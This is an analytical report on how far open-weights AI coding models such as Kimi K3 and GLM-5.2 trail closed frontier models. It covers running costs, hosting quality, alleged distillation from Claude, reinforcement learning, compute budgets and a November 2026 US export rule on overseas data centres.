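GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per task on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1 and 37,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But most hosts charge $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, while Opus 4.8 costs $25, so GLM-5.2 would have to produce more than five times as many tokens as Opus 4.8 before its output cost more. However, Theo, a developer whom thezvi quotes, says that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, when set to medium effort, are both cheaper and smarter than GLM-5.2.

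An open model can cost more to run than a leading closed one. When Artificial Analysis ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office projects, the model cost $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8. It took 56.4 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5, the only model that ranked higher. Its 120,000 output tokens per task accounted for only $1.80 of the cost. The rest went to input, much of it presumably history that the harness sent again over an average of 83 turns. Kimi K3 did much better work than Opus 4.8 on this test, so the higher cost may have been worth paying.

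Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, seems to have found the opposite. His Kimi K3 session cost $7.18, and he calculated that the same tokens would have cost $11.96 with Opus 4.8. But he notes that Opus might have used a different number of tokens. Artificial Analysis's comparison is more reliable because it measured the tokens each model actually used, although AA-Briefcase tests office work and Dubach was coding.

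Kimi K3 cost $0.98 on Schmalbach's coding task, compared with a reported $8.32 for Fable 5. But it took 17 minutes, longer than Fable's 15 or Sol's 10. The extra time may matter more than the price to a developer who waits for each result, but it matters little for jobs that run overnight.

### The same weights from different hosts

Willison found nine companies offering GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter. They all start from the same weights, but the model may perform differently depending on the host. A host can save memory by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits and can make the model less accurate. It can also set a shorter context limit than the model supports, so the harness has to summarise or drop earlier work sooner. Bugs in the host's software can break the model's tool calls.

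Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures this last problem. Moonshot sends about 4,000 requests to each host and compares the answers with those from its own service. It checks whether the host's copy calls a tool in the same situations and whether the calls follow the required format. The table shows some results for Kimi K2 Thinking from November 2025. The last column gives the chance that ten calls in a row, about as many as the Tokyo date fix needs, would all have the right format.

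| Host | Correctly formatted tool calls | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.0% | 90% |
| Google Vertex | 85.8% | 22% |
| Together | 84.6% | 19% |
| Chutes | 83.1% | 16% |

When a model formats a tool call badly, a good harness reports the error so the model can try again, and usually the only loss is time and tokens. Still, a developer using one of the weaker hosts could easily have blamed Kimi for the host's faults. Some of these faults were fixable. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, had similar trouble with Kimi K2. Its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises users to get copies of the model with a newer chat template, which arranges messages and tool descriptions into text for the model.

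Moonshot released a broader set of six checks with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many odd benchmark results had come from hosts using the wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its words, so the first check confirms those settings. The other five are two tests with images, a mathematics test with very long answers, the tool-call test and SWE-bench. The long answers can reveal damage from quantisation that short tests miss. None of the six directly tests the context limit. The SWE-bench check, which most resembles agentic coding, is not public, so outsiders can't repeat it.

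Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard, so it has a reason to find fault with them. But others have complained too. In the Hacker News discussion *Kimi vendor verifier*, the operator of a small gateway said he had removed every third-party host because some were clearly lying about quantisation. This is one person's account, but customers do have trouble checking what hosts tell them about quantisation.

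Closed models can also change without notice, but usually only their developer or an approved cloud company runs them. Hosting faults therefore tend to make open models look further behind in use than in their developers' own tests.

### When a few months matter

A lag of several months matters most on long jobs that nobody supervises. One of the users thezvi quotes has models build a JavaScript engine, the program that runs code in a web browser, and checks each engine with more than 90,000 tests. GLM-5.2 was by far the best open model but only twelfth overall. The user praised its code and thought its weakness was setting priorities over a very long job. A supervisor could correct its priorities along the way, but in an overnight run, getting them wrong might waste the whole night's work.

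A wrong choice in difficult debugging or design can have serious consequences and be hard to notice. Kimi K3 did ordinary work well enough that Dubach forgot he was using it, but he still preferred Opus for the hardest decisions because it handled unclear instructions better and stopped when it should.

The lag matters much less for routine changes that a developer will review anyway. Many of these take a person less than an hour, and open and closed models are closer on such short tasks. Mozilla says both can do tasks that take a person up to eight hours, but this is too generous, because its estimates rest on 50% time horizons, the task length at which a model fails half the time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a company that began using a router, which sends each request to a suitable model. The cost of some advanced tasks, including coding, fell by as much as 56%, and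 quality fell by 2%.

Some companies can't let their code leave their own machines, so they have to choose among models they can host themselves, however far ahead the closed models are. The full version of GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes. One user ran a version quantised to four bits per weight on six workstation graphics cards at about 30 tokens a second. At that speed, the 43,000 tokens of an average Intelligence Index task would take about 24 minutes, and the quantised model might be less accurate than the one in the published tests.

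## What helps open models catch up

Developers of open-weights models stay within months of the frontier with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Open developers keep up partly by copying the leaders' ideas and by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs or judgements. How much distillation helps is disputed, and no published experiment seems to measure its effect in a leading open model. The open developers' own methods are better documented, especially having models practise on tasks that a computer can check.

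### What a follower can skip

A company at the frontier has to find out which ideas work, and many don't. A follower at least knows that the result is possible, and papers or gossip often narrow the search. Epoch gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team with little public information came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less computing power.

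If a leader uses 20 units of compute on experiments and 5 on the final training run, a follower that skips three-quarters of the experiments needs 10 units instead of 25. Real followers probably skip less than that, because MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final runs.

Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new technique on the day it came out might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps improving. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's first reasoning model, which is consistent with spending a short time working out the method and a few months building the model. Closed developers also learn from open developers' papers. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

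### Four things to learn from a stronger model

In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. The word originally had a narrow meaning, which RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* separates from today's looser one. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. In the original method, the student learns to match all the teacher's probabilities, by making this sum as small as possible:

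loss = −Σ q(w) log p(w)

Here q(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, p(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. At one point in the Tokyo repair, the teacher might give 70% to the name of one time-conversion function and 25% to another. The student learns from this single example that both are reasonable.

If the student has only the teacher's text, the sum shrinks to one term, for the token the teacher picked. The student then needs many examples to learn what it could have learned at once from the full probabilities. People usually mean training on text alone when they say that Chinese developers distil Claude or GPT.

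A recorded coding session is also text, but it covers the whole job, including each command, result and edit. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts without providing better ones.

| What the student learns from | Through a closed model's API | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full output probabilities | no, or only in part | yes |
| Text | yes, but usually without the full reasoning | yes, with the reasoning |
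| Coding sessions | yes, but usually without the full reasoning | yes, with the reasoning |
| Grades | yes | yes |

Access to token probabilities has shrunk. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that only OpenAI still returns them for its newest models, and only with reasoning turned off. Google stopped after Gemini 2.5, xAI's current models return none, and Anthropic's main API has never offered them.

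In a coding session, a closed developer can hide only the model's reasoning between steps. The harness runs on the customer's side, so every command and edit has to reach it in readable form.

Rival developers can collect text, sessions and grades from OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, but generally may not train competing models on them. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) notes that OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's forbid it without permission.

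### Recorded sessions and the limits of imitation

Public code repositories are full of finished changes, but they rarely show how the programmer searched the project, which tests failed or which ideas went nowhere. An agent has to do all of that, so recordings of a good agent at work fill a real gap in the training data. *SWE-Next* (2026) describes a typical way to make and use them:

1. Collect tasks from real software projects, leaving out any project that appears in SWE-bench.
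2. Have a strong agent attempt the tasks, and record every action and result. The teachers here were Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.
3. Select the useful recordings, which came to about 3,700.
4. Train the student to produce the teacher's next action, given everything that came before it.

The training ran on eight graphics processors, so a university group could afford it.

How a developer builds the sessions a student model trains on can matter as much as which teacher model it learns from. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) kept the teacher, the harness and the student's training the same and changed only how it built the sessions. Adding sessions from problems the teacher would have failed without help raised the student's success rate on SWE-bench tasks by 8 percentage points. The teachers, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-5, were both open-weights models.

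Imitation has a weakness on long jobs, however. The teacher's recordings mostly show situations that a competent agent gets into. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made, it is in a situation it has never seen, and it may go on to make worse ones. Suppose the student slips with a small probability ε at each step and does nothing useful afterwards. A slip at step t of a job with T steps wastes the T − t steps that are left, so on average

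wasted steps ≈ εT² / 2

If ε is 0.1%, a student wastes about 0.2 steps on a 20-step job and about 20 steps on a 200-step job, so making the job ten times as long multiplies the waste by a hundred. A student that recovered immediately from every mistake would waste about 0.2 steps on the 200-step job.

An older method called DAgger deals with this by letting the student act and having the teacher supply the right next step from each point the student reaches. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to language models. The more common remedy is to let the student practise and learn from its own results.

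### What Anthropic and the US agencies allege

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026)). In a letter dated 10 June, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that ran for six weeks that spring (Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026)).

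Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. The last column applies that average to the other companies, so its figures are only rough. A dash means the value is unconfirmed.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Tokens, very roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading | 1 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, vision | 26 billion |
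| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use | 100 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | – | 220 billion |

Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models took only about 4 billion tokens, so the three larger campaigns could have made a real difference. DeepSeek's campaign was small by comparison, but Anthropic can count only the traffic it detected on its own models.

For coding, what the campaigns targeted matters more than the totals. Anthropic says that all three February campaigns targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, and that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The quick switch suggests that MiniMax thought the data were useful. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic uses the findings to argue for chip export controls.

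In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on the distillation of American models by Chinese developers. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They based this judgement on the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns, which don't show how much the companies' models improved as a result.

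Some of the advisory's details are also puzzling. It lists Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, five weeks before Claude 3.7 and more than six months before GPT-5, so those two models could have helped only with later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to use. The agencies may have good evidence that they can't publish, but the public version does not support a claim as strong as "critical core".

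Chinese officials rejected the advisory the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance. The commerce ministry instead called distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. In private talks in July, Chinese regulators had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

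People closer to the matter also disagree, according to Reuters. A US official said the government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation is widespread, but the cases it describes are fairly modest. In one, researchers turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model.

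### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable 5?

The advisory says Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made the same accusation. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks this is unlikely to have mattered because of the timing. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3 and was unavailable for about three weeks of that time, which left a little over two weeks of access. That is very short, because developers use a teacher model's text mainly near the start of post-training and have a lot of work to do afterward. Moonshot could still have added some data late.

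The timing does not rule out older models as teachers, such as the Claude 4 models that the advisory also lists. It also does not rule out Fable 5 as a teacher for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came three months later and had much more post-training.

Kimi K3's poor results on hacking tests may be another sign that it was distilled from Claude, whose filters would have kept such material out of the training data. But distilled models don't always have this weakness. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, cited GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills to argue that distilled models no longer always fall short of the original's full performance. Lebovic was replying to an April 2026 White House memo that said they do.

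### Experiments that measure the gain

In mid-2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said he had seen no good analysis of how much distillation helps. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much it helps before restricting anything. Existing experiments use small models and mostly test mathematics.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from three closed models, and compared it with the same model trained on questions and final answers alone:

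| Training data | GSM8K, school word problems | MATH, competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The worked solutions helped a great deal on the easy problems, but on the harder ones they added between one and five points to what the answers alone had achieved. Some of the GSM8K gain may also come from learning how to set out a solution, because the untrained model scored below 1%, which suggests it was hardly attempting one.

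DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 gives a better idea of what a larger student can learn. Epoch AI compares the results by size, counting the parameters each model uses at a time:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

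Without a teacher model, reaching such scores would have taken several times as much initial training for GPQA's science questions, and hundreds of times as much or more for MATH. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computing power needed several-fold across a broad range of subjects, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. None of this evidence comes from long coding tasks. A direct test would be to train two versions of one large model, one with closed models' outputs and one without, and then train both on the same practice tasks.

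### Practice on tasks with automatic tests

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Coding suits this well because hidden tests can do the grading. GRPO, a method from DeepSeek, compares each attempt with the others on the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model attempts the Tokyo repair eight times and two attempts pass, each of which receives a reward of 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Because the attempts include the model's own mistakes, it can learn to recover from them.

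If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Distillation helps most in this case. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If imitating a teacher first raises that rate to 20%, the chance becomes 83%. For the same reason, one recipe in *SWE-growth* (2026) trains only on the 2,194 problems that the model solves some of the time.

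*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that the large gains come from this practice stage and that a teacher is useful only for getting started. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from scratch without any teacher's reasoning, which worked but was less efficient. On this view, cutting Chinese developers off from American models wouldn't slow them much, and the main difficulties are building varied tasks and tests that a model can't cheat. Beren works at Zyphra, which also trains on other models' outputs, so he knows distillation first-hand but isn't a neutral judge of it.

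Lambert's view has changed in a similar way. In February he thought that distillation was probably a large part of why open models kept up, though he expected it to matter less as reinforcement learning grew. When he wrote about Kimi K3, he thought distillation's effect was shrinking. He also doubts that closed models do much of the grading during reinforcement learning, because it would cost too much. Anthropic did catch DeepSeek using Claude as a grader, but at eight attempts per task, the 150,000 exchanges would cover fewer than 19,000 tasks once, even if every exchange had graded an attempt.

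However, practice and distillation are harder to separate than Beren suggests. According to Anthropic, distillers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. Lambert says prompts are now often the hardest thing to get, especially ones with a well-designed environment to practise in. A closed model could therefore contribute a lot to a student model's practice without providing any answers.

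Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 13% for Kimi K3, which is still the clearest sign of what post-training can do for agentic coding. Moonshot hasn't shown how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning or where the training tasks came from.

### Larger models and cheaper attention

Open models have also grown. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2, and according to Moonshot's Kimi blog, the company's models were the largest open ones for nine of the twelve months before K3's launch. This growth probably helped open models catch up. scaling01 estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 has roughly 1.5 trillion parameters, based on a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor. If that is right, Kimi K3 needed to be almost twice as large to beat it on some tests.

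A model this large would be too expensive to run if it used every parameter for every token. Much of Kimi K3 is split into 896 groups of parameters called experts, and the model uses 16 experts at a time. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimates that about 50 billion parameters are active for each token, less than 2% of the total.

Long coding sessions create a different cost. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so it has to store data about every token, and the store grows with the history. Three-quarters of Kimi K3's attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) instead, which keeps a memory of fixed size. For each token, it looks up what the memory holds under that token's key and corrects the difference:

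new memory = faded old memory + key × (new value − value found under that key)

Only the remaining quarter of the layers need a growing store, which is why Moonshot measured memory savings of up to 75% on an earlier experimental model. That model also produced text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of history. These savings don't by themselves make a model better at programming, but they make long sessions cheaper to run, including the many thousands that reinforcement learning requires.

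Another developer has tested KDA independently. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing a similar method from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next with KDA, while changing nothing else, raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points and the score on a general knowledge test by 5 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The report gives no coding result for the change.

Moonshot's other innovation, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw more on some earlier layers than others instead of adding them all equally. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this change matched an ordinary one while using 20% less training compute, which makes training 1.25 times as efficient. Moonshot claims that all its changes together give an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times over Kimi K2. If the gains multiply, KDA, the experts and better training data would have to account for the other factor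 of two. Moonshot's launch post doesn't give separate figures for them.

An early version of Kimi K3 also helped Moonshot develop the model, doing most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on graphics processors.

### Building on one another's work

Moonshot published KDA and Attention Residuals with code, so others could use them within months. Published weights also let outside researchers study the finished model. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) analyses the 186 settings in Kimi K3's weights that determine which earlier layers the model draws on, which only the developer could do with a closed model. Lambert thinks this sharing lets Chinese companies settle on good methods faster than American ones, whose staff exchange secrets informally. But closed developers can read the same papers and share much less in return, so publication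 mainly helps open developers catch up with each other.

Open models can also replace closed ones as teachers. Thinking Machines, an American company, trained its open model Inkling independently at first, then used data from Kimi K2.5 to begin its post-training, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This is legal, whereas using Claude or GPT in the same way would break their terms. An open teacher may also be an adequate substitute, since Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher and that developers of fully open models have had trouble using the strongest ones in their training recipes.

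### Are Chinese models really improving faster?

On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones since between August and October 2025. In July 2026, scaling01 projected from trend lines that the Chinese models would take the lead in late 2027. Nearly all of them have open weights, so this trend would mean that open models are catching up if it reflected general ability.

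Moonshot and Z.ai, the two fastest Chinese developers, still had higher peak rates of improvement than the leaders when scaling01 converted the index scores to log-odds. The conversion stretches the ends of the index's 0-to-100 scale, to test whether the leaders may have gained fewer points because they were nearing the maximum. The result isn't surprising, because the top scores were then around 60, where the scale is hardly compressed.

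But the conversion can't correct for individual tests that have saturated. Suppose an index averages two tests. The leader scores 95% and 25%, which average to 60, and the follower scores 75% and 25%, which average to 50. On the easier test, the leader can gain at most 2.5 index points, while the follower can gain 12.5. The follower will seem to catch up even if both improve equally in ability. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro widened when Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests in October 2026, which fits this explanation, although the weighting also changed.

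Epoch's index handles saturation better, and there the picture is different:

| Developer | Gain in ECI points per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 (18 without Mythos Preview) |
| Z.ai | 16.2 |
| OpenAI | 14.3 |
| Moonshot | 13.8 |

Z.ai was gaining slightly faster than OpenAI, but neither Chinese company matched Anthropic, and scaling01's lines for China and the US never cross. The faster Chinese progress is therefore probably limited to the kinds of tests that dominated the Intelligence Index, mainly agent tasks and short coding problems. Developers can train models for such tests directly, and had more reason to after Artificial Analysis added its first agentic tests in September 2025. The gain may come partly from tuning to those tests and partly from real progress at well-specified coding work.

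scaling01 also used the date of the acceleration to guess when large-scale distillation began, while admitting that the estimate wasn't very good. The advisory does date Moonshot's campaign from at least mid-2025 and several others from late 2025, which roughly fits. But scaling01 picked the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, whose risky bets may simply have paid off, and a year of scores is too short to tell a teacher's help from better practice or luck.

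## What keeps closed models ahead

Closed developers have more computing power than open ones, more customers who code and more revenue. Lambert thinks these advantages should already have produced a growing lead. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he calls it surprising that the best closed models didn't pull away between mid-2025 and mid-2026, given how much more computing power closed developers put into training and research. He still expects American closed developers to draw clearly ahead.

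Computing power is the best documented of these advantages, and a US rule of November 2026 could increase that advantage. The arguments for the others are mostly theoretical so far.

### Training runs

A developer uses computing power to train the finished model, to run experiments beforehand and to serve customers. Outsiders usually compare training runs, because they can estimate those from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from:

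operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI lists training estimates for some models next to their scores on its general index, the ECI:

| Open-weights model | Closed model | Training operations, open and closed | Ratio | ECI, open and closed | Open model came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 142.2 and 142.0 | 93 days later |
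| Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ and 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 11 | 148.2 and 150.0 | 173 days later |
| Kimi K2.5 | Grok 4 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ and 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 86 | 148.2 and 147.4 | 202 days later |

Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Part of each saving probably comes from methods that improved for everyone in the months between the two releases. Even so, using more computing power for training doesn't guarantee a higher score. If Epoch's estimate is right, xAI used 86 times as much on Grok 4 as Moonshot used on a model that scored slightly higher.

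Epoch's data don't include training compute estimates for the flagships after Kimi K2.5, but the formula allows a guess for Kimi K3. With about 50 billion active parameters and an assumed 40 trillion training tokens, its initial training would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice as many as Kimi K2.5's.

Closed flagships may have grown less than people thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. These include some of the models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most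 of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods.

OpenAI gained more from learning how to do reinforcement learning than from a better pretrained model. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, and o3's was barely lower, yet the three scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than all three but scored only 137.

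If the guess for Kimi K3 is about right, most of the 2026 Claude models used at most eight times as much computing power. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that a claim about most models is consistent with larger runs for Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. Open developers are trying to match these three models.

### Experiments and customers

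Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The methods that make a training run cheap mostly come from earlier experiments. *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview on the investor-run site Air Street Press, describes how ideas that survive testing go to the people who plan the big training runs, who want to reduce uncertainty before they commit the computing power.

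Suppose a developer can test ten times as many designs as a rival, and the designs' effects on efficiency vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1%. On average, the best of 10 designs improves efficiency by about 1.5%, the best of 100 by 2.5% and the best of 1,000 by 3.2%. Testing 100 designs instead of 10 therefore raises the gain by about two-thirds. Extra experiments help more if the developer can combine several good ideas, or if some ideas show their value only in large models that a poorer rival can't afford to test. They help less if the rival can read about the winning design a few months later.

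Closed and open labs differ much more in total computing power than in the size of their training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that speed, OpenAI's whole fleet could repeat Kimi K2.5's training run in under two and a half hours. OpenAI can't use the whole fleet this way, because many of the chips are serving customers. Total computing power also doesn't determine the ranking, since Anthropic had significantly less than OpenAI at the end of 2025 and its models have often led since.

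Serving customers takes chips that labs could otherwise use for research. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a finding from May 2026 that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. Four days after Kimi K3's launch, Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot had stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the chips to serve them.

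Anthropic has started to disclose how it divides its computing power, one of three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The same figures from Moonshot and Z.ai would show how much computing power they have left for experiments after serving customers. That amount is probably a better guide to their prospects than the size of their last training run.

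### The US rule on overseas data centres

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, put a rule into effect that it says is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries (BIS, 2026).

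The rule requires a chip seller to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same applies to anyone who later resells the chips or switches them to such a use. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

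The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Cornelißen converts this to about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. At the speed assumed above, 750 H100s would need more than seven months to repeat Kimi K2.5's training run and about seven years to repeat GPT-5's. Below the threshold, a Chinese developer could still do useful experiments but couldn't train a competitive flagship model in a reasonable time.

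Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. BIS is taking comments until January and could still change the details.

A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, that the rule could delay new models from Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has usually released a major model every six months, but it expects to need at least twice as long if it loses all access to chips abroad, which would push Kimi K4 to mid-2027 at the earliest. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model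 with roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation, and the chip rule could delay the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs like models three to four times as large.

### What slower releases would do to the lag

The lag grows between releases, so if each new open model arrives equally far behind,

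average lag = lag at release + half the interval between releases

By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was about three months behind the frontier when its weights came out. If every Moonshot model started that close and a new one came out every six months, the lag would grow from three months to nine between releases and average six. With a release every twelve months, it would grow from three months to fifteen and average nine. Doubling the interval would therefore add three months to the average lag.

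Slower releases could leave Moonshot's models further behind the frontier. The models had been gaining 13.8 ECI points a year, or 6.9 in six months, while the frontier gained 14 a year. If the next major release takes twelve months and still adds only 6.9 points, the frontier will have gained 14, and the new model will trail it by about six months more than the last one did. Every later release at that pace would add another six months to the lag.

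| Moonshot's releases | Lag at release | Lag just before the next release | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Every 12 months, as close to the frontier at release | 3 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| Every 12 months, with the same gain in points as before | 9 months | 21 months | 15 months |

The last row describes the period after the first slow release. The actual outcome would probably fall between the second and third rows. A year gives Moonshot time to adopt other developers' ideas, but it would have fewer chips to try them on.

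The effect on open models as a whole should be smaller. These figures treat Moonshot as the only open developer and count only its major releases. An update, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out about three months after K3 and brought the lag back down. An American developer such as Amazon could also take the lead among open models, since the rule doesn't limit its access to chips.

The frontier may not keep up its pace either. Cloutier and colleagues count a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days on average in their period of agentic models, compared with every 120 days in the period before. But on 30 November, according to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay would shorten the measured lag only once open models reached the level of the delayed model.

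### Training on what users do

Coding products give closed developers training data that is hard to buy elsewhere. Suppose the programmer at the Tokyo shop uses a closed model, and its first edit also changes the monthly sales report. She undoes that part, tells the model that the report has to stay as it is, and accepts the second attempt. The session contains a task from a real project, a mistake and its correction, and her decision to accept the result.

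If her contract allows it, the company behind the model can use all of this. It can turn the task into a practice environment with automatic tests, train the model to prefer the second edit to the first, or treat her acceptance as a reward in reinforcement learning. In online reinforcement learning, the company repeats this last step continually, so customers' reactions to one version of the model train the next.

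Users sometimes accept bad code and reject good code. If they misjudge the code 20% of the time, the average difference in reward between good and bad work shrinks to 60% of its true size, and the company needs nearly three times as many sessions to learn the same thing. The owner of a popular coding agent can collect the extra sessions with little difficulty, but a newcomer would struggle to.

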